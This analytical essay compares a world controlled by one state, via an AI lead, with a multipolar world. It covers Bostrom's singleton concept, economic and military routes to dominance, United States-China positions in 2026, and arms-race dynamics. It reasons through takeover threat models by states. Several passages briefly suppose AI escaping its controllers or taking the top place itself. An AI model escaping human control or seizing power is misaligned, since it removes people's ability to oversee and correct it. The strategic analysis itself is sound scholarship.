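# Control of the world by one state compared with a multipolar world

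## What a singleton is and what it is compared with

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, taking it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. He meant it to cover many arrangements, most of which do not involve conquest. Progress in artificial intelligence has since drawn attention to one arrangement in which a single government, most plausibly that of the United States or China, gains such a large lead in AI that no other country can resist it. The usual alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powers are each strong enough to resist rule by any other.

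People disagree about whether a singleton or a multipolar world would be worse, partly because they use "singleton" for different things. One writer means a world federation and another an American or Chinese empire.

### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not use these powers much. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in people's daily lives. A singleton must also have no equal within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies could challenge it.

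In Bostrom's account, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton. A singleton could also exist without a ruler. Suppose that a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept the code, and can check and enforce compliance, those still outside benefit from joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. *The Future of Human Evolution*, a companion paper of his, adds a stable alliance of leading powers as another example. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, all these cases require humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

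World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton among many. According to Bostrom, all the types can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain from general restraint but nobody gains from restraint alone. This ability is the core of his case for a good singleton, while his main worry about a bad one is that it would have no outside competitors. The definition does not imply tyranny or uniformity. A singleton could be as internally varied as a liberal democracy, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to micro-management, since only some singletons would be.

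The first power, as he words it, is open to an objection. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post, defines an inevitable threat as one that will eliminate an agency sooner or later, whatever the agency does. If every possible agency faced such a threat, none could prevent every threat, and strictly speaking there could be no singletons. The objection seems right about the wording, but it matters little to a comparison with multipolarity. The relevant threats there come from rivals and rebels, and a government could be safe from those even if the death of the Sun would eventually destroy it.

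### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also proposes the singleton hypothesis, which is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He treats it as an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His main reason is that political units have grown over history, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with multinational organisations and regional alliances now above them. If this trend continued, it would lead to a single unit. He thinks better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography might make a strongly centralised one harder to form.

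Political units have merged into larger ones over the past ten thousand years, but this is weak evidence that they will eventually merge into one. Units can go on merging for a very long time without reaching that point, and the number of sovereign states has risen since 1945 as the European empires broke up. *The Future of Human Evolution* partly answers this point by warning against judging the matter by passing trends in international affairs. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to using today's regional alliances as evidence for a singleton.

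The hypothesis implies little about the United States or China, since it is compatible with a federation that nations join freely in the year 3000. It does matter for the comparison, because if some singleton is coming eventually, a multipolar world is a stage on the way, and much of that world's value depends on what kind of singleton it would lead to.

### What artificial intelligence adds

Bostrom also describes a faster route to a singleton than gradual merger. One agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) and use it to stop others from catching up.

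Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, with each generation helping to build a better one. This very fast progress is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers or controllers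 did not intend.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the period, since a technology that would have sufficed for world conquest in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because a state may be able to ruin a rival it could not rule. People argue over whether the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 was such an advantage. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, one reader proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and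 most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have overrun the rest of Europe. Both were only plausible guesses, but the second reader considered how much damage the other side could absorb and still fight, which the first had left out.

An actor can also have such an advantage without using it. *Superintelligent takeover*, an article in the magazine Dialogue Review, reports Bostrom's view that human governments may hold back where an artificial system would not, partly because people dislike betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A government that uses its advantage might later give the power away. Lock-in is a further condition, in which institutions or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Bostrom thinks that a singleton *might* be permanently stable, which allows for one that lasts only twenty years.

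Experts disagree about whether AI could give any state this kind of lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their views into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to advance about as quickly but think that people will lose control of it, so that no government wins. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance between states. A one-state singleton built on AI is plausible only if the dominance doctrine is at least partly right.

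### Who can say no to whom

Four situations are easy to confuse, and a simple test separates them: who can refuse whom, and get away with it?

In a one-state singleton, the government of one existing state or the people who control it make the highest decisions. No other government can refuse it anything it is determined to have. If the state remains a democracy, its own voters and courts can still stop the government, but a farmer in Peru who lives under the same decisions has no vote and no standing in those courts. If a small group has captured the state, nobody can refuse that group. A state could hold this position without formally declaring an empire. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, because its governing board would have final authority over systems that nobody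 else could match. The project could still hand power back, but only if it chose to.

A singleton formed by agreement has the same reach, but several governments set it up and share its decisions. Its members can refuse one another within the rules they have made. Forethought prefers a multilateral AGI project to a single government's partly because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. How much outsiders can refuse depends on which countries have joined. Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democratic countries to a body that includes every country. A Chinese government left out of such a coalition would see little difference between it and a singleton run by one state.

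A hegemon has less control than a singleton. Around 2000 the United States had the largest economy and by far the strongest armed forces in the world, and its preferences shaped trade, finance and security almost everywhere. Other countries could still defy it. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 against American wishes. In 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. Russia and China had nuclear arsenals, and China's economy kept growing.

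Hegemony is hard to distinguish from a singleton when the leader intends its lead to last. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, on the hope of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage over autocracies. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposes that once the United States is sure to win, it should offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime. China could then refuse many of Washington's demands, but perhaps only for as long as Washington kept its word. In both cases, if the leader can permanently prevent the weaker side from catching up, it has at least the external half of Bostrom's first power, however leniently it treats everyone else.

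In a multipolar world, at least two powers can refuse each other on anything that touches their survival. (Scholars often call a world with exactly two such powers bipolar, but here it counts as multipolar.) The present world is multipolar in this sense. Rendall and colleagues note that China and the United States lead in AI development, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A small state beside a large one may have very little ability to refuse it. Rivals can still cooperate, and they often keep the treaties they sign, but no authority above them can enforce those treaties. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Rendall and colleagues think that a decisive lead in AI could turn anarchy into hierarchy, with one state on top. They add that an AI beyond human control might take the top place itself, which would create a singleton that belonged to no state.

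### Outcome, attempt and entitlement

Whether a one-state singleton would be worse than a multipolar world can be a question about which outcome is better, whether anyone should try to bring a singleton about, or who is entitled to decide. Writers often treat an answer about outcomes as an answer about attempts. *Singleton*, an online essay on the risks and benefits of world government, holds that a single government would reduce most of the largest dangers to humanity, except a stable global tyranny, and that whether to advocate or oppose more global coordination depends on how likely such a tyranny is. Bostrom separates the questions more carefully in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he writes that even if only a singleton could avert ultimate catastrophe, which policies to promote now is "a separate question". He adds that creating a singleton by force, against opponents with real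 power, could be harmful and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one sometimes could be too.

Someone can think a singleton would be better than a multipolar world and still have reason not to try to create one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an American official rates a multipolar world at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a singleton under her own government at 80. Suppose also that an attempt to create that singleton has an even chance of success, and that failure means nuclear war or the loss of control over AI, which she rates at 0. The expected value of the attempt is then 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, which is less than the 60 she gets by not trying. The chance of success would have to exceed 60/80, or three in four, before trying made sense to her.

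That calculation assumes that the multipolar world survives if she does nothing. Suppose instead she is certain that China will otherwise establish its own singleton, which she rates at 20. Holding back is then worth 20 and trying is still worth 40, so she favours trying. She would favour it even if she rated a multipolar world at 95 and wished that nobody would try. A Chinese official whose ratings mirrored hers would reason the same way, and each would give the other reason to fear a rival singleton.

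This arithmetic does not give either official the right to act on it. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, so either government would be deciding mostly for people who never chose it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in 1947, before it had any of its own. The post accepts the logic that the alternative was to give up the advantage and live through the Cold War, and says that Americans held back "because we weren't psychos". One can believe that an American victory in 1947 would have spared the world four decades of nuclear danger and still deny that any government may kill huge numbers of foreigners to achieve it. The post also imagines using superintelligence to change a regime without bloodshed, but the people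 concerned would still not have consented.

Consent may be easiest to obtain early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could make a binding agreement in advance that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each side should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. This is true of anyone who values each further share less than the one before, but it no longer gives a side a reason to share once it has won.

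## How one state could gain control of the world

A government with a large lead in AI could try to disable its rivals' armed forces, or it could let its economy outgrow theirs without attacking them. Its AGI project could also put it in charge of the world even if it never planned to take over. These routes overlap in practice, but each depends on a different kind of lead and gives rivals different chances to resist.

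### Disabling rivals' forces

New weapons have rarely given their inventors lasting control, because rivals copy them. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. AI could change this by speeding up research and production so much that rivals couldn't copy new weapons in time. In an online debate about AI and economic growth, one participant suggested that a lead of about twenty years in military technology has been close to decisive over the past century. If AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be equal to fifty years of normal progress. Between 1940 and 1990, the leading militaries acquired jet fighters, nuclear weapons and satellites.

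Forethought thinks that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly build its own army, "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers" and stop others from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. It calls these possibilities speculative. Disarming a nuclear power without bloodshed would be especially hard. The attacker would have to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, then disable the weapons or block the launch orders, all before the other government noticed and used its weapons.

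Even a small failure rate would ruin a plan to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the rest. The chance of disabling them all is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2 per cent, and on average six survive. At 99.9 per cent per warhead, the chance of complete success is still only about 55 per cent. Real failures would not be independent, since an attack on the rival's command system might stop every launch or none. States also prepare for the loss of command. British submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for use if the government has been destroyed.

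A state that disarmed another country would still have to make it obey. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban for twenty years, yet the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. An army of machines might remove some of the limits that American forces met there, since it would not depend on recruits or on voters' patience with casualties. To control the world by military force, a state would therefore need one advance that defeats nuclear deterrence and another that makes occupation easy to sustain. With only the first, it could stop other governments from threatening it but could not run their countries.

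### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a route to world control that involves no aggression and breaks no international norms. Davidson looks only at the economics and does not consider whether others would use force to stop the leading country.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. AGI might break this pattern because a country could use its output to build computers and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

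He models the process with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t), where Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. In this model, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and exchange neither goods nor technology. At first, the larger economy grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller one at 1 per cent.

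| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

Most of the divergence comes late. The ratio takes 25 years to go from 2 to 3, but later takes only four years to go from 11 to 51. A government that checked the ratio in year 25 might see little to worry about. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must stop holding before then, when growth meets some physical limit. The leader's eventual dominance depends on how close to year 50 that happens. Davidson says that for one country to produce the vast majority of the world's output, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. He thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

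Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest. If countries trade extensively, their combined economy matters more than each one's own, and the biggest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country gained AGI at once and the others formed a bloc, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can exclude the rest without being outgrown. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. He points out that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (The multiple has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole.) China might pass one half instead if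 superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Britain is a precedent for one state growing much faster than its rivals for a time, but Germany and the United States adopted its methods and then overtook it in industry.

Even a country with more than half of world output could not make everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, involves many steps in different countries, and one step depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half afterwards. It might also threaten to stop trading in order to get terms that preserved its lead, or it might withdraw gradually and accept slower growth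 for a while. That period would be short if the economy were doubling every year, or every week.

That reasoning assumes the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units out of 100 and keeps only a third of its output after the break, while the others keep two thirds of theirs because they can still trade among themselves. The leader then has 20 units and the others about 27, so it has lost the majority the plan depended on. I would expect at least some of this asymmetry, because ASML and the other suppliers would be on the others' side.

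Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Others can copy techniques that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He gives the recent example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. He also points to OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time. The graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of any system they can pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

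Trade would spread the technology even without theft. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials lie outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. Davidson imagines superintelligent American systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run and shut out friendly democracies.

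He concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, if they extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make such an effort, since it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and stop any sale it disliked. An open society would find it hard to hold back its own companies for years, so if a *single* state did outgrow the world in this way, we would have more reason than usual to suspect that a few people controlled it.

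In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that a head start in an intelligence explosion would slow diffusion. Engineers copy foreign products at human speed, so if the leader were advancing 100 times faster than normal, a product would be obsolete long before they had copied it. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit once AI systems did the secret work. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which would speed up copying, and that companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the gains or wait and deal with the runner-up. He accepted that AI six months behind the leader's might be too weak for the job during a very fast explosion. But he expected the gap in AI to close once software progress slowed, and followers could then catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast industry can grow. If robots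 and machinery can double in under three months soon after the explosion, the leader may pass half of the world's useful capital before anyone catches up, but a six-month head start is worth much less if doubling takes a year.

Davidson's last objection concerns precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of output, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop everyone. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and a single government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer works better for one state than for an alliance, whose smaller members would have good reason to worry about being excluded next.

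Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more resources than any rival. A country with 60 per cent of world output would become dominant if it could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Davidson is unsure whether it could, because other countries would see the danger and might claim their own shares. His weaker claim requires a country to take only a share of those resources equal to its share of world output. A country that had reached 90 per cent of world output through better technology would eventually run out of things to discover, and without new resources the others would catch up. If it took 90 per cent of the solar system first, it would keep its share after losing its technical lead.

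### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a different model, with two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware available to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience and data that improve the AI, and extra income that pays for more hardware. Two things limit the lead: the follower copies the leader's technology, and the leader's own market fills up.

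The central result is easiest to see when hardware is plentiful. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has ended, and with the signs arranged so that all four constants are positive, they change at these rates:

- change in x = β·z − a·x
- change in z = ρ·x − b·z

Here β measures how much use improves quality, and ρ how much quality increases use. The constants a and b measure how fast each gap closes by itself. If β·ρ is greater than a·b, any initial lead grows. Otherwise the lead fades. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a "scaling wall", β·ρ is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and a·b is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In another, a "development flywheel", β·ρ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a·b is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead keeps growing over twenty years, even when hardware is moderately scarce and AI is no more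 productive than people.

An intelligence explosion can also lead to lasting economic dominance, because the gap in AI quality then widens by itself instead of closing. Sytsma finds that an explosion is sufficient for such dominance but not necessary. Shortages of chips or data centres slow the leader at first, but can later protect it if it invests its extra income in hardware faster than the follower can. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the divergence without preventing it.

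Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, drawing the constants from wide ranges. Two patterns recurred: either diffusion and other frictions eroded the lead, or a modest lead grew into an extreme one. The follower did much better when it acted while the gap was small. Late action could still delay or prevent dominance that came from accumulated use and investment, but it had little effect on an explosion already under way.

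These results challenge part of Davidson's conclusion. Davidson argues that the leader has to stop its technology from spreading, but in Sytsma's model the leader's advantage grows even when technology spreads freely, provided that the leader learns and invests faster than the follower copies. The leader also does not need more than half of world output. But the evidence for strong feedback is thin. Sytsma had no historical data for β and ρ and let each take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, so the number of simulated worlds in which one bloc dominates does not indicate how probable dominance is. The model also holds the rate of catch-up constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model could settle at a very large but finite size. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly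 and works reliably, with no accidents or loss of control.

A huge economic gap would not by itself amount to control. Sytsma uses a hundredfold difference in income to mark an extreme case, and distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. This is partly because China protects North Korea. A state that had outgrown all others would face no such protector, but it would still face nuclear weapons. It would probably have to use its wealth to pay for the military advances described earlier before it could form a singleton.

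*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI arrives. Jacob Stokes finds in it that AGI does not automatically give a country dominance. He also considers that China might get there first through a surprise breakthrough, and points to its progress in robotics. The United States might then try to steal or reverse-engineer the Chinese system, but he warns that for decades its intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets. The spread of AGI to a second country therefore depends partly on whether that country has prepared to copy it, and the United States would need time to prepare.

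AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* is more sceptical. It argues that neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough even for hegemony, because such a lead requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend, and many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will suddenly start improving itself faster than people can improve it. Sytsma's flywheel partly answers this objection because it needs no sudden breakthrough. The leader would still have to defend its lead, in a sense, by continuing to learn more from its use of AI than rivals learn by copying.

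### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's research note on AGI and world government, which it describes as work in progress, starts from the point that every AGI project must have someone choose the rules and aims its AI follows. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve later changes. If the AI reliably follows these rules, the board controls both that AI and the systems it helps to build. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion then puts those systems beyond everyone else's reach, the project decides for some period what happens to the world.

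A government could gain this control without intending to. It might start the project to cure diseases or to keep up with a rival, and discover afterwards that no other government could refuse its demands. Forethought says the argument could fail if progress meets bottlenecks, competitors catch up within months, or the AI escapes its controllers. How much power the project gains depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders, such as the companies that make its chips.

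It also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own state can watch it, threaten it and take it over. Davidson calculates how fast a company would have to grow to exceed the rest of the world's productive physical capital, about $400 trillion, by growth alone. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor matched its AI, its capital would need to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. He originally estimated that capital would double in about a year after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later came to think faster doubling more plausible, because the relevant moment is the end of the explosion in software, when the company's AI would be well beyond AGI.

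A government-led project has no such authority above it, so it is the more plausible way for one state to gain control of the world. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking, unless the leading country shared its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. To work, those threats would have to be early and believable. Forethought thinks they would be less likely to succeed against a consortium of governments, which would have more military power and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

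The argument is stronger on authority within the project than on how that authority would extend to the rest of the world. A board can have the final word over the most capable AI and still lack the robots, energy or access to foreign territory to enforce its decisions. To become a government, it would have to follow at least part of the military or economic route. The argument adds that an institution set up to manage research could end up deciding whether and how to do so, perhaps within months.

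### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States led China in frontier models by a matter of months. After a summit in Washington that month, Donald Trump claimed a longer lead, saying that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both figures fall within the range of head starts that Sytsma simulated, only some of which lasted.

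The gap in hardware was wider. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's clusters of processors that train and run AI, and China had 15 per cent, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*. China has put more of its effort into using AI. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in written testimony that Chinese policymakers cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about AGI, partly because Chinese companies lacked computing power and capital. In Sytsma's terms, China is behind on quality and hardware and is competing on use, and being months behind on models may matter less if its factories adopt them sooner.

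Trump described the competition over AI as having a winner. On 19 November, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", his preferred name for AI, and that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, he said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that remark in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), crediting CBS News.

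In July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

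Neither leader has said that he wants to govern the other's country, and each one's position suits his country's place in the race, since the country ahead gains by keeping its technology to itself and the country behind gains from sharing. China used its own advantage in much the same way in 2025, when it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, whose supply it dominates. Xi's speeches are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead in AI, and Trump's talk of winning is weak evidence that Washington has a plan for what would come after.

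Actions are better evidence of whether the United States is making the concerted effort that Davidson thinks necessary. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that a day earlier the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Together, the restrictions and the declaration resemble an early version of Davidson's trading bloc.

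Trump, however, left open the sale of older chips to China, and admitted that China would develop its own if it could not buy American ones. *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that he also threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax might keep AI hardware at home, but as he described it, it would also apply in allied countries such as Japan and Britain. It would strengthen the United States at the expense of the allies whose output a bloc would need. In late 2026 American policy was slowing diffusion to China, but it was not clearly aimed at either a lead for an alliance or one for the United States alone.

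The two governments have also agreed on a few precautions, though none of them limits how far ahead either country may get. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

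In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment brings AI closer to the security services, but private companies still develop the leading American models. The government-led project in Forethought's argument would require the state to take charge of that work.

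## The dangers of continued rivalry

If no state gains control of the world, the great powers will still face one another's weapons, including some not yet invented. Bostrom lists four problems that a good singleton could solve but many independent powers might not: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards ways of life that almost nobody would want. In each case, every power acts sensibly for itself, but together they produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

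### Results that nobody wants

Suppose two states can each build a new weapon or refrain. If both refrain, each saves money and has a fairly safe peace, worth 3. If both build, neither gains on the other and both have paid for the weapons, so each gets 1. If only one builds, it can bully the other and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a state does better by building (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore build and get 1 instead of 3, so the race leaves them worse off even if it never ends in war.

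Rivals can avoid this arms race if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. A state that breaks an agreement gains 1 in the first year and then loses 2 in every later year, once the other side has built the weapon too. Restraint is the better choice as long as each side can detect cheating quickly and neither can win outright before the other responds.

Some weapons would remove the protection that rival states get from being able to retaliate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom notes that American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack and strike back. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker could not find them all. He then imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Either side might have expected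 to survive if it struck first, and each would have had to fear that the other was about to strike for the same reason.

Rivalry can also push governments to accept a risk of accident that they all consider too high. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance of this, and that ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not. Two governments that each suspect their AI might escape control are in a similar position if each expects the other to go ahead.

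The race for space is the most remote of the four problems, and the one with the most detailed model. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines ships that land at a star, found a colony, gather resources and send out more ships. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an unclaimed star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. A simplified version of his equation gives the average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier:

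G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered, minus the fixed amount needed for a launch site, C is the amount needed for each ship, and A is the number of ships that must leave for one to arrive. Suppose G were 100. Some colonists could then launch earlier or fly further between stops, lose more ships, and still have more than one successful descendant each. They would reach the next stars first, so after many generations the frontier would consist of their descendants. The process would stop only when G had fallen to 1. A colony might then gather enough for a thousand ships and lose 999 of them, having used almost everything it produced to gain speed.

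Some resources would escape this waste, since Hanson's model allows for large unused regions behind the frontier, where the few remaining colonists are in a hurry to catch up. He also assumes that colonies act independently and differ enough in their aims for selection to work on them. A civilisation that wanted happy lives as well as territory might lose little by sending out fast ships first and making good use of each star after the frontier had passed. How well this worked would depend on whether it could hold those stars against later arrivals. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and contrasts this with the biological world, where genes and tribes coordinate only locally.

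Bostrom's reasons for a singleton include, surprisingly, the risk of extreme inequality. A single state, elite group or individual could gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. An advance agreement to share the gains, of the kind that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, faces a commitment problem, because a party cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement after becoming stronger. Each power therefore tries to gain the advantage itself, although most must fail.

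Bostrom accepts that the winner might form a singleton of its own, but argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. This advantage belongs to a singleton formed by agreement. For everyone outside the winning country, a one-state singleton could be the outcome Bostrom wants to avoid.

Harmful evolutionary pressure works through small differences in growth. One group of companies, states or AI systems might reinvest everything it can and grow by 10 per cent a year, while another spends part of its income on art, leisure and the care of people who produce nothing, and grows by 9 per cent. If the faster group starts with 1 per cent of the economy, it will have more than half after about 500 years, even if neither group attacks the other. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worries that beings who gave up play, and perhaps even consciousness, could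 outcompete those who kept them.

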